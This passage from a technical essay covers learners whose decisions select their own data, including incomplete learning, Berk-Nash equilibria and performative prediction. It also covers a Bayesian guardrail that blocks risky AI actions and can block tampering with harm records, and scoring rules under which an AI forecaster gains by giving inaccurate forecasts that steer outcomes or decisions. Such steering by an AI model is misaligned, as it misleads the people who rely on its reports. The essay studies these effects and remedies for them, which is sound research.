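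The method also requires labelled examples of every task, scoring them again after each update, and knowing which task a new question belongs to. Rescoring a few hundred examples takes little compute, even for a company that updates its model every five hours. Correct labels are harder to get, and the stored examples must keep resembling what users actually ask. If a developer fills the buffer from deployment records, the model's own confidence may have influenced which cases it contains, as with Cursor's Tab.

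## When the model's decisions select the data it sees

A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and Tab gets no reaction to the suggestions it withholds. In both cases, the model's decisions determine which data it sees. A Bayesian learner whose model is right can often ignore this selection and stay calibrated. It may still fail to find the truth, because its decisions can keep it from seeing the data that would correct a mistake.

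### Selection that a learner can ignore

Let $r_{t-1}$ be the record before step $t$. The learner takes action $a_t$ with probability $\pi(a_t \mid r_{t-1})$ and then observes an outcome $y_t$. Under hypothesis $h$, the whole record has probability

$$P(r_n \mid h) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi(a_t \mid r_{t-1})\; p_h(y_t \mid a_t).$$

The factors $\pi$ are the same under every hypothesis, because the learner chooses actions based on the record without knowing which hypothesis is true. They cancel in Bayes' theorem, so the posterior is the same as if the learner had fixed these actions in advance. Statisticians call such selection ignorable. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) uses this likelihood for a seller whose prices depend on earlier sales.

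The condition is that nothing outside the record influences the choice. Tab's decision to show a suggestion depends on the programmer's code and the model's weights, so it meets the condition if Cursor records both. Discarding Composer's invalid tool calls did not meet it, because the outcome determined whether an example stayed in the data.

If selection is ignorable, the learner also stays calibrated on average over its prior, as it would with a fixed source of data, even if it stops collecting data early.

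### A lower bound on the weight of the truth

There is also a guarantee for one fixed truth. Let $h^*$ be the true hypothesis, $w_t$ its posterior probability after $t$ steps, and $m_t(y)$ the learner's predictive probability for the next outcome, given its action. If $y$ occurs, Bayes' theorem multiplies $w_t$ by $p_{h^*}(y)/m_t(y)$. Under the true process, the expected value of the inverse weight is then

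$$E\!\left[\frac{1}{w_{t+1}}\right] = \sum_{y} p_{h^*}(y)\,\frac{m_t(y)}{w_t\,p_{h^*}(y)} = \frac{1}{w_t}\sum_y m_t(y) \;\le\; \frac{1}{w_t},$$

where the sums run over outcomes that are possible under $h^*$. The inverse weight is therefore a supermartingale, a sequence whose expected next value is never above its present value. This holds whichever action the learner takes.

By Ville's inequality, the probability that a non-negative supermartingale starting at $c$ ever reaches $c/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. Here $c = 1/w_0$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ the weight of the truth never falls below $\delta w_0$. For the learner that gave the programmer's true acceptance rate a prior probability of 1%, that weight stays above 0.1% forever with probability at least 90%, whichever suggestions the learner decides to show.

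The bound does not guarantee that the weight will grow. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which it stays low. The first observation has a 10% chance of occurring under the true hypothesis and is certain under a rival, and the two make identical predictions from then on. If the true hypothesis started with a small prior, it has a one-in-ten chance of losing about nine-tenths of its weight and never regaining it. A learner can create the same situation if it stops taking the actions that would distinguish two hypotheses.

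### Using the bound to block dangerous actions

Bengio and colleagues use the bound to design a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI system proposes and rejects it if the risk of harm is too high. The guardrail considers many theories of the world, each of which gives a probability of harm. Averaging these probabilities could hide a danger that only the true theory predicts, so the guardrail uses the highest probability given by any theory that is still plausible.

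To find the plausible theories, it ranks all theories by posterior probability. It keeps each theory whose probability is at least $\alpha$ times the total probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory is on the list at every step. When it is, the highest harm probability given by any theory on the list is never below the true one.

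The researchers tested this in a simulated game with ten actions. A hidden string of ten binary digits determined the average rewards, giving 1,024 equally likely hypotheses. Any reward above a threshold counted as a fatal explosion. The agent learned only from its own choices. Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with $\alpha$ near zero rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With $\alpha$ near one, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent died often. With $\alpha$ in between, it performed much like a guardrail that averages the hypotheses. A 95% guarantee in this game requires $\alpha$ below $0.05/1024$, or about 0.00005, which is at the cautious extreme.

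The guarantee assumes that the true theory is in a countable list and has a positive prior probability. It also assumes that the guardrail can compute the posterior and find the most pessimistic plausible theory. Bengio and colleagues list both computations as open problems, along with limiting overcaution.

The record of harm can also be wrong. The theories "harm occurred" and "the software recorded harm" lead to the same predictions while the recording works, so no data can separate them before the first failure. If $\alpha$ is small enough, the list very probably contains both theories until then. If the first theory counts tampering with the record as harm, the guardrail could in principle block a first attempt to tamper.

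### Giving up on a good option

Suppose in each round a learner chooses between a safe option, which it knows succeeds 50% of the time, and a risky option with an unknown success rate. It starts with a uniform prior on that rate and picks the risky option whenever its estimate of the rate is at least 50%. The risky option's true success rate is 60%.

After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, the estimate is $(s+1)/(s+f+2)$, which is at least one half exactly when $s \ge f$. The learner therefore switches to the safe option as soon as failures outnumber successes. It never switches back, because choosing the safe option provides no data about the risky one.

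Let $x$ be the probability that this ever happens. The first trial fails with probability 0.4, and the learner gives up at once. If it succeeds, failures must gain on successes by one, and then by one again, which has probability $x^2$. Hence

$$x = 0.4 + 0.6\,x^2,$$

which has the solutions 1 and $0.4/0.6 = 2/3$. Successes outpace failures in the long run, so there is some chance of never giving up, and the smaller solution is the right one. Two times out of three, the learner permanently abandons the better option. Ten compulsory trials at the start would lower that probability only to about 41%.

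Doob's theorem does not prevent this, because it assumes that draws from the true distribution never stop. The learner also remains calibrated on average over its prior. If it faced many risky options with rates spread uniformly between 0 and 1, it would abandon 69% of them, and 28% of the abandoned ones would have a rate above 50%. This is consistent with its posterior, which gives a 25% probability that the rate is above 50% after a single failure and a somewhat higher probability if the learner gives up later. The posterior therefore gives the right overall frequency of mistakes, but the learner cannot identify which abandoned options were mistakes because it collects no more data on them.

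A greedy algorithm always takes the action that looks best on current data. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows exactly when such algorithms succeed, assuming a finite set of hypotheses that includes the truth. The greedy algorithm's average loss per round goes to zero if knowing the average reward of any inferior action would be enough to show that it is inferior. Otherwise there is a "decoy", a false hypothesis that is right about the reward of some inferior action but ranks that action best. The algorithm then has a positive probability of repeating the inferior action forever if it starts with one trial of each action.

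In the example above, the safe option is worse than the risky one, and a risky rate of 33% is a decoy. The greedy algorithm succeeds if the learner knows that the two success rates add up to a fixed total, because the learner can then work out the risky rate from the safe option's results. Slivkins and colleagues conclude that the algorithm usually fails for most reward structures of interest. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) proves similar failures for Bayesian learners who act on their posteriors.

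### Incomplete learning

Even a learner who plans ahead may never learn the truth. Economists have studied this problem since *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974), which considered a seller with a finite set of possible prices. As Harrison and colleagues summarise the result, even a seller who follows the optimal policy is not certain to learn what demand is like. *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (Easley and Kiefer, 1988) proved under general conditions that beliefs converge, but not necessarily to the truth, and that incomplete learning is sometimes optimal. An experiment costs money now and pays off only later, so after enough bad luck it is rational for an impatient seller to stop experimenting.

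A learner can also get stuck even when it keeps observing outcomes. Harrison and colleagues describe a seller who knows that the chance of a sale at price $p$ is either $1.4 - 0.9p$ or $0.8 - 0.3p$. The lines cross at a price of 1, where both give a 50% chance of a sale. If the seller gives the second line a probability of 2/3, the price that maximises expected revenue is 1. Customers' decisions at that price give no evidence about which line is correct, so the seller's belief stays at 2/3 and the price stays at 1.

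Suppose the seller starts at even odds and always charges the price with the highest expected revenue. Harrison and colleagues prove that its belief can approach 2/3 but never jump past it. If the second line is true, the belief must therefore converge to 2/3. If the first is true, it converges either to 2/3, with some probability $x$, or to zero. Averaged over both cases the belief is a martingale, so its expected limit equals its starting value:

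$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23\,x = \tfrac12,$$

which gives $x = 1/2$. The seller gets stuck in three cases out of four and loses 6% or 8% of the revenue it could have earned, depending on which line is true. Yet its forecasts at the price of 1 are perfectly calibrated, because half of the customers do buy.

Small changes to the policy fix this. In simulations, the uncorrected seller had lost about as much revenue after 500 customers as 27 customers would bring in at the best price, and the loss kept growing. When the seller had to keep its price at least 0.2 away from 1, the total loss levelled off at about 7 customers' worth. Charging a test price of 0.5 whenever the belief came within 0.3 of 2/3 reduced the loss to about 4 customers' worth over 2,000 customers. Both fixes require knowing which price is uninformative, and this is easy with two hypotheses but much harder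 with many.

### How much exploration is enough

A learner with a correct model needs informative trials to continue indefinitely, but they can become rare. If the learner with the risky option tries it with probability $1/t$ in round $t$, the number of trials grows without limit and the estimate converges to 60%, while the share of rounds used for exploration goes to zero. But convergence is very slow, with only about 14 trials expected in the first million rounds. Exploring in a fixed 1% of rounds would give about 10,000, but if the option is bad, the learner would keep getting worse results in those rounds.

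Easley and Kiefer's *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data* (1989) shows that some policy arbitrarily close to optimal always learns every parameter that the data can identify. Other policies just as close to optimal behave very differently in the long run, so good performance is weak evidence that a system is still learning.

### Selective labels in lending

Lending is a standard example of selective labels, where a decision determines which cases ever receive a correct answer. Pricing problems in consumer credit prompted the work of Harrison and colleagues. Suppose a lender approves every group of applicants whose estimated repayment rate is above the break-even rate. Each group is then like the risky option above, and a few early defaults can permanently shut out a creditworthy group. If the lender bases its decisions only on recorded information, the selection is ignorable and the lender's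 estimates for approved groups remain sound. Its estimates for rejected groups depend on old data and its assumptions.

Those assumptions can sometimes replace exploration. Slivkins and colleagues find that if rewards are a linear function of each case's characteristics, the greedy algorithm succeeds when the cases are diverse enough. A lender could then infer the repayment rates of rejected applicants from its loans to approved ones. If the learner assumes only that similar cases have similar rewards, the greedy algorithm fails for almost all problems. A lender can therefore learn about the people it rejects by assuming a specific formula, which may be wrong.

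Selection is not ignorable if the decisions depend on information that the record lacks. Suppose that half the applicants with a certain credit score have steady jobs and repay 90% of the time, and the other half repay 50% of the time. A loan officer asks about their jobs, approves only those with steady ones and writes down only the score. A model trained on these loans predicts that 90% of applicants with that score repay, and it looks perfectly calibrated on the recorded loans. If the lender then uses the model to approve everyone with that score, only 70% repay. More of the officer's records would only reduce the model's uncertainty around the wrong figure. Approving some applicants at random would reveal the error, but some of those loans would go bad.

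The timing of observations can select data in the same way. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, analyse a worker who does not realise that layoffs are more common when jobs are scarce. The worker looks for jobs mostly in bad times, becomes too pessimistic about finding one and accepts wages that are too low.

### Berk-Nash equilibrium

The worker's model is misspecified. With a fixed source of data, a misspecified posterior generally concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth in KL divergence. When the learner chooses actions, each action produces its own distribution of outcomes, and a hypothesis may fit one action's outcomes well and another's badly. If the learner takes action $a$ in a share $\sigma(a)$ of rounds, the relevant divergence is

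$$K(\sigma, h) = \sum_a \sigma(a)\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P_0(\cdot \mid a)\,\|\,P_h(\cdot \mid a)\bigr).$$

The closest hypothesis now depends on $\sigma$, and $\sigma$ depends on what the learner believes. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define an equilibrium as a $\sigma$ for which some belief meets two conditions:

- every action that $\sigma$ uses is optimal given the belief, and
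- the belief gives positive probability only to hypotheses that minimise $K(\sigma, h)$.

They prove that if behaviour converges, it converges to such an equilibrium. The name combines Berk, whose theorem covers fixed data, with the Nash equilibrium of game theory, which requires correct beliefs. Actions that the learner never takes have no weight in $K$, so its beliefs about them can be wrong without worsening the fit.

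One of their examples is a buyer who bids for goods and learns an item's value only after buying it. Better items have higher asking prices, but the buyer assumes that price and value are unrelated. Suppose asking prices are uniform between £0 and £100 and each item is worth £30 more to the buyer than its price. The best bid is £30, which wins items worth £45 on average. The buyer takes this £45 as the value of every item and calculates that a bid of £22.50 would be best. The lower bid wins cheaper items, worth about £41 on average, so the buyer lowers its bid again.

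The bids converge to £20. At that bid, the items the buyer gets are worth £40 on average, and £20 would be the best bid if value and price were unrelated, as the model assumes. This is the Berk-Nash equilibrium, and expected profit per bid has fallen from £4.50 to £4. If the buyer could see the value of every item, including those it failed to buy, it would bid £40 and also make £4. It would bid too high instead of too low and lose the same amount of profit, because its model would still treat value and price as unrelated.

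### Beliefs that never settle

Sometimes no single action is an equilibrium. Nyarko (1991), in *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles*, showed that a misspecified learner can keep changing its action forever. Esponda and Pouzo give a more general version in which a seller can charge 2 or 10 and assumes that sales fall along a straight line whose slope and height lie within certain limits. The true line lies outside those limits. The cycle is easiest to see if the seller considers only two of the permitted lines:

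| Price | True average sales | Sales if $40 - 3p$ | Sales if $37 - 3.5p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 | 34 | 30 |
| 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 |

Whichever line the seller believes, it charges the price at which the other line predicts sales correctly. A seller that believes the first line expects revenue of 68 at the low price and 100 at the high one, so it charges 10 and sells 2 units, as the second line predicts. A seller that believes the second line expects 60 at the low price and 20 at the high one, so it charges 2 and sells 34 units, as the first line predicts.

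If sales vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1, each period at the high price moves the log-odds towards the second line by 32 on average, and each period at the low price moves them back by 8. The seller therefore charges the low price about four-fifths of the time, forever. Starting from even odds and ignoring the noise, the seller's odds swing between about 3,000 to one for the first line and 26 billion to one for the second. Average revenue is 58.4, compared with 68 from always charging the low price.

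In the mixed Berk-Nash equilibrium here, the seller charges the low price in 80% of periods and assigns a probability of 5/9 to the first line. The equilibrium correctly describes how often the seller charges each price, but not what the seller believes at any moment. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) finds that the frequency of actions also converges in some of Nyarko's examples, although the actions do not. It gives other examples in which even the frequency keeps changing.

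### When more learning makes decisions worse

In 2018, Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack published a model of an overconfident learner whose decisions get worse as it learns. Esponda and colleagues describe the model as a case where overconfidence distorts what the learner infers about another quantity it needs to choose well.

Suppose, for example, that output is $a + be - e^2/2$ plus noise, where $a$ is the learner's ability, $b$ is the quality of its team and $e$ is the effort it invests in the team. The best effort is $e = b$. Ability and quality are both 10, and the learner starts with the correct belief about the team but is certain that its own ability is 26.

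1. It chooses an effort of 10 and expects an output of 76, but the average is 60.
2. Since it never doubts its ability, it blames the team and lowers its estimate of $b$ to 8.4.
3. It cuts its effort to 8.4. Output falls to 58.7, which is again below what it expected, so it lowers its estimate further.

The estimate and the effort both converge to 8, where output is 58. The learner now predicts 58, so its forecasts are right on average and don't lead it to revise its estimate or effort. It predicts that returning to an effort of 10 would reduce output to 56, but output would rise to 60. If its effort had stayed at 10 throughout, its estimate of the team would have stopped at 8.4 and its output would have stayed at 60.

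Exploration would only partly correct this learner. Trials at an effort of 10 would move its estimate of the team back towards 8.4, but not to 10, because it would still attribute the whole shortfall to the team. Esponda and Pouzo point out that a misspecified learner's beliefs can stay wrong, and keep depending on its own actions, even if it never stops experimenting.

### Known conditions for convergence

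According to Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, Easley and Kiefer showed that if a learner's model is correct, its beliefs converge for almost every true parameter under the prior. The limit may still be an incomplete belief, like the seller's 2/3.

Several partial results cover misspecified learners. The 2018 model of overconfidence converges because its effects always push in the same direction. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) proved convergence when states and actions are continuous and a single number can summarise the learner's beliefs. Esponda and colleagues reduced the general problem to tracking the frequency of past actions. After many rounds the posterior is concentrated near the hypotheses that minimise $K$ for that frequency, so a type of differential equation can describe how the frequency changes in the long run. If the hypotheses differ in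 only one parameter, a two-dimensional diagram is essentially enough to determine whether behaviour converges.

Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack proved in 2021 which actions are stable, meaning that learning reliably converges to them from suitable starting beliefs. An action is stable if and only if it is the single best choice under every belief over the hypotheses that best fit the outcomes it produces. Neither price in the two-line example meets this condition.

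Jin extends this work to models in which many parameter values fit the data equally well, as they do in neural networks. In one example, a worker has a disappointing career, either because the worker has no ability or because circumstances exactly cancel the ability the worker has. Both explanations fit perfectly, but the first fits under any circumstances, while the second fits only for one exact combination of ability and circumstances. After $n$ observations, the parameter values that still fit well form a strip around the first explanation, with an area proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, and a patch around the second, with an area proportional to $1/n$. The odds in favour of the first therefore grow like $\sqrt n$ for any smooth, positive prior the worker starts with.

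When the learner also acts, this preference among equally good explanations can make it cycle forever, even if its model is right. Jin shows that this can happen only for a set of true parameters with prior probability zero, so it does not contradict Easley and Kiefer's result.

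## When predictions change the outcomes

The learners in the previous section forecast the results of their own actions. Many deployed models only issue a forecast, and people act on it, which can change the outcome. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, and the extra cost makes default more likely. Even if every outcome is observed, the true probability still changes whenever the model's forecast does.

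### A loop in one equation

Suppose that after a forecast of $p$ an event has probability $a + bp$. The number $b$ is the forecast's influence. It is positive for the bank and negative for a traffic app whose warnings of a jam lead drivers to avoid the road. If the developer retrains the model on plenty of data from its latest version, the next forecast is the frequency of the event under the current one:

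$$p_{t+1} = a + b\,p_t,$$

with 0 and 1 as lower and upper limits. The table follows three such loops.

| Times retrained | $a=0.1,\ b=0.5$ | $a=1.1,\ b=-1.2$ | $a=0,\ b=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.350 | 0.440 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.275 | 0.572 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.238 | 0.414 | 0.500 |
| 13 | 0.200 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| 14 | 0.200 | 1.000 | 0.500 |

Unless $b = 1$, only the forecast $p^* = a/(1-b)$ can equal the outcome rate it produces. Any other forecast misses by $(1-b)(p-p^*)$. With $b = 0.5$, the matching forecast is 20%, and the error starts at 15 percentage points and halves with each retraining. With $b = -1.2$, the matching forecast is 50%, but each retraining moves the forecast to the other side of it, 1.2 times as far away. The forecast eventually alternates between 0% and 100%, both of which are wrong.

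With $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, every forecast is self-fulfilling. A model that assigned 0% or 100% to each case at random would be perfectly calibrated and have an AUROC of 1, even though it used no information about the cases. Collecting more data from the same loop would never reveal that its forecasts were random.

The oscillation depends on training only on the latest data. A Bayesian learner that treats the event as a coin with a fixed bias pools all its data, so its forecast is roughly the average outcome so far. If every round supplies the same amount of data, its forecasts with $b = -1.2$ are 0.55, 0.44, 0.506 and 0.502, and then approach 0.5. Pooling makes the forecasts converge for any $b$ below 1, but it slows convergence when $b$ is positive. With $b = 0.5$, the pooled forecast is still about 1.7 points too high after 100 rounds, while retraining on only the latest data gets within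 0.03 points after ten.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) extends the equation to forecasts that differ from case to case. In one example, a platform predicts how long visitors will watch each video and promotes those with the longest predicted watch times. The average watch time of video $x$ is then $\alpha f^*(x) + \beta h(x)$, where $f^*(x)$ is the video's quality and $h(x)$ is the prediction. Plain retraining converges from every starting point exactly when $\beta$ is between −1 and 1.

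When predictions influence outcomes more strongly, retraining needs a correction to converge. Hardt adds a penalty of $\delta$ times the squared prediction to the training loss, which divides each new prediction by $1+\delta$. Retraining then converges whenever $|\beta| < 1 + \delta$, but the penalty worsens calibration. In the oscillating example, a penalty of $\delta = 0.5$ makes the forecast settle at about 41%, and the event then happens 61% of the time. Discrimination can still be good, because with a large enough penalty the platform's predictions end up proportional to quality and so rank the videos correctly. If influence varies between videos, even the ranking can be wrong.

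One can also measure the influence and calculate the matching forecast directly. The forecasts 0.55, 0.44 and 0.572 change by −0.11 and then by 0.132. Dividing the second change by the first gives $b = -1.2$, so $a = 0.44 + 1.2 \times 0.55 = 1.1$ and the matching forecast is 0.5. Hardt proves that this works from any two successive updates, even if retraining would diverge. The method needs enough data to make sampling noise negligible, and it fails if the influence changes between rounds.

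### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the general theory. They introduce a distribution map $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, which gives the distribution of the data that appear when someone deploys the model with parameters $\theta$. The map itself does not change over time, so deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution. If $\ell(Z;\theta)$ is the model's loss on an observation $Z$, there are two ways to define a good model:

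$$\theta_{\mathrm{PS}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, E_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}})}\,\ell(Z;\theta), \qquad \theta_{\mathrm{PO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, E_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

The performatively stable model $\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}$ has the lowest loss on the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. The performatively optimal model $\theta_{\mathrm{PO}}$ has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data that its own deployment would produce.

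Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the stable and optimal models can differ. A feature $X$ is 1 or −1, the model forecasts heads with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta X$, and the true probability is $\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$. Under squared error, the stable model is $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal one is $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With $\mu = 0.1$, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $X = 1$, the stable model forecasts 62.5%, which matches the true probability of heads. The optimal model forecasts 66.7%, but the true probability is only 63.3%. Its squared error is still slightly lower (0.2333 against 0.2344) because exaggerating the forecast makes the coin more predictable.

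Their main theorem says when retraining reaches a stable model. It has three conditions.

- If the parameters move by a distance $d$, the distribution of the data moves by at most $\varepsilon d$. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance one must shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
- The gradient of the loss is smooth, changing at a rate of at most $\beta$ as the parameters or the data change.
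- The loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least $\gamma$.

Moving the parameters by $d$ then shifts the gradient by at most $\varepsilon\beta d$, and the minimum of a loss with curvature $\gamma$ moves by at most $\varepsilon\beta d/\gamma$. If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, each retraining brings any two models closer together, and the sequence converges to a single stable model. For squared error, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2, and in the one-equation loop $\varepsilon = |b|$, so the condition reduces to $|b| < 1$.

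Retraining can fail if any of the conditions is not met. If the loss is $y\theta$, which is linear in $\theta$, and outcomes are $y = \varepsilon\theta$, the best $\theta$ between −1 and 1 is always the endpoint with the opposite sign to the last $\theta$. Retraining then flips between −1 and 1 forever, however weak the influence $\varepsilon$ is. A neural network's loss is generally not convex in its weights, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the models that companies now update from deployment. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes extensions to several competing models, to effects that build up over time and to training on generated data. All of these extensions also require the feedback to be weak enough.

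Perdomo and colleagues also show that stable and optimal models lie within $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ of each other, where $L$ bounds how fast the loss changes with the data, so a developer loses little by aiming for stability when predictions only weakly influence outcomes. The difference matters more for a system that learns to maximise its score, because it can learn to do so by changing the outcome.

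### Why accurate reports stop scoring best

A proper scoring rule rewards accurate forecasts only if the forecast cannot change the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies forecasts that can, made by an expert, human or AI, who knows that reporting $p$ makes the event's probability $f(p)$ and chooses the report with the highest expected score. A report is accurate if it is a fixed point, $f(p) = p$.

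For a yes-or-no event, any smooth proper scoring rule gives an expected score of $G(p) + G'(p)(q-p)$ when the report is $p$ and the true probability is $q$. Here $G$ is a convex function, equal to the expected score of an accurate report. Substituting $q = f(p)$ and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$G''(p)\,\bigl(f(p)-p\bigr) + G'(p)\,f'(p) = 0.$$

At an accurate report, the left-hand term is zero. The other term is the gain from moving the event's probability towards values that earn better scores, and it is zero only if the report has no influence at that point or $G'(p)$ is zero. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for $f$ drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best report strictly between 0 and 1 is almost surely inaccurate.

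With the Brier score, the error of such a report is $p - f(p) = f'(p)\,(p-\tfrac12)$. The table applies this formula to events whose accurate forecast is 20%, with $f(p) = a + bp$.

| Influence $b$ | Accurate forecast | Best-scoring report | Frequency of the event after that report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 16.3% | 19.6% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 10% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0% | 10% |

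The last row shows the loop in which retraining brought the forecast to 20%. An expert that optimises its expected Brier score would instead predict 0%. The event would still happen 10% of the time, but the expected score would be 0.10, which is better than the 0.16 for an accurate forecast of 20%.

For yes-or-no events, a different scoring rule can make this error as small as desired. The error is $f'(p)\,G'(p)/G''(p)$, so a rule with $G'(p) = e^{Kp}$ limits it to the influence divided by $K$. With $K = 50$, the best report in the last row becomes 22%, and the event happens 21% of the time. But the penalty for the same small misreport is then about 4,000 times as large near a probability of two-thirds as near one-half, so a model trained on this score might learn to forecast well in only part of the range. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the penalties vary exponentially under every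 rule that is this accurate.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When forecasts only weakly influence outcomes, the smallest error any rule can guarantee is at least proportional to that influence. In a simulation with five outcomes, the researchers drew 1,000 random linear response functions and found the report with the best expected Brier score for the 948 on which the search finished in time. The distance between the reported and actual probabilities averaged 0.10 and exceeded 0.138 for a quarter of the functions. These were toy functions, so the results provide little evidence about how strongly real forecasts influence events.

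Several different forecasts may also be accurate. In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of a bank run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Given how readers respond, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate. Retraining moves a forecast just below 60% down to 10% and one just above 60% up to 90%, so a small difference in the initial model can determine whether the bank is likely to fail. The Brier score rates 10% and 90% as equally good. The exponential rule would favour 90%, and its mirror image would favour 10%.

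Oesterheld and colleagues therefore suggest training methods that hold the outcomes fixed while they adjust the forecast, as retraining does. When such a method converges, it reaches an accurate forecast, and the starting point determines which one. The method doesn't favor forecasts that cause a bank run, but it can still converge to one.

### Forecasts that depend on the response

Sometimes no accurate forecast exists. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a stylised example from the Covid-19 pandemic in which every forecast is wrong. If the forecast probability of many infections is above one half, the government imposes social distancing and there are few infections. Otherwise it does nothing and there are many infections.

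They propose to forecast the outcome separately for each response, for example many infections without distancing and few with it. The government's choice still depends on the forecasts, but both remain correct whatever it chooses. This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the response. If a grim forecast also makes people stay at home voluntarily, the chance of infection without distancing again depends on the forecast. Boeken and colleagues prove that if one knows only which variables can affect which others, this condition is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that a correct conditional forecast exists.

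Ordinary scoring rules can reward a false forecast when forecasts influence decisions. Suppose a project succeeds 50% of the time under plan A and 25% of the time under plan B, and a manager picks the plan with the higher forecast. Accurate forecasts lead to plan A and an expected Brier score of 0.25. If the forecaster instead gives plan A a 20% chance and plan B an accurate 25%, the manager picks plan B and the expected score improves to about 0.19 (lower is better). The false forecast is never tested because the manager doesn't try plan A. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule with varying rewards avoids such problems for every possible way of responding to forecasts.

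One of the two proposed remedies rewards the forecaster according to the decision-maker's own result, plus a small proper score for the forecast of the chosen plan. The proper score must be small enough that the forecaster doesn't gain by leading the decision-maker to a worse plan. In the example, if success earns 1 and the scaled score ranges from 0 to 0.2, an honest forecast earns 0.65 on average and the false forecast earns about 0.41. Whoever sets the reward must know how the decision-maker chooses and a lower bound on the difference in value between plans.

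The other remedy removes the reward for predictable events. The expected Brier score is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, and the forecaster gains by steering towards a low $q(1-q)$. Boeken and colleagues score only the first part. Since $q$ is unknown, they estimate that part from $n$ outcomes of the same forecast, among which the event happened with frequency $\hat q$:

$$(\hat q - p)^2 - \frac{\hat q(1-\hat q)}{n-1}.$$

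The subtraction corrects for sampling noise, so the estimate is right on average for any $n$ of at least 2. A single estimate can still be negative. In the one-equation loop with $b = 0.5$, the estimate's expected value is smallest at the accurate forecast of 20%. The remedy requires repeated outcomes under the same forecast, which loans provide but a single bank run does not. It also checks forecasts only for responses that someone has tried.

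Conditional forecasts also simplify retraining. If forecasts affect outcomes only through the response, and the model is correctly specified, one round of retraining with enough data gives the correct forecast for every response that occurred, and later rounds do not change it. The selection problem from the previous section remains, because the model learns nothing about responses that its forecasts discourage.

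### Coverage after the loop has settled

A forecast that changes behaviour can break the exchangeability that conformal intervals rely on. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) ask what coverage is possible once retraining has reached a stable model $f^*$. They measure a model's influence on the data by a number $L$. If two models are a distance $d$ apart, the probability of any event differs by at most $Ld$ between the data distributions they produce. In the one-equation loop, $L = |b|$.

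If $L$ is 1 or more, no method can guarantee the chosen coverage at a stable model for every such system while also guaranteeing sets that ever exclude an answer. This holds for any finite amount of data. The proof uses two coins whose bias depends on the forecast $\theta$:

$$g_+(\theta) = \min(\theta+\varepsilon,\,1-\varepsilon), \qquad g_-(\theta) = \max(\theta-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon).$$

Under $g_+$, heads are slightly more common than forecast until the forecast reaches $1-\varepsilon$, and under $g_-$ they are slightly less common until it reaches $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the two coins differ by at most 0.2 percentage points at any forecast, but their stable forecasts are 99.9% and 0.1%. A prediction set that covers 90% of tosses without allowing both answers must be "heads" under $g_+$ and "tails" under $g_-$. For any sample size, if $\varepsilon$ is small enough,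 no method can reliably tell from the data which coin is in use.

This result describes the worst case, so many individual systems with $L \ge 1$ may still allow useful intervals. It also concerns coverage at the stable model, so a developer who freezes the current version, collects new outcomes under it and calibrates on them still gets the usual guarantee for that version, whatever $L$ is. The theory allows the data to depend on the model's forecast but not on the interval, so the guarantee could fail if users reacted to the interval.

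When $L$ is below 1, coverage at the stable model is possible but takes more data. Suppose the probability of heads is $a + L\theta$. The stable forecast is then $a/(1-L)$, and an error of $\delta$ in estimating $a$ becomes an error of $\delta/(1-L)$ in the stable forecast. Since sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the data needed for a given accuracy grow by a factor of order $1/(1-L)^2$, which is about 4 at $L = 0.5$ and 100 at $L = 0.9$. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that no method that gives informative sets can improve on this rate.

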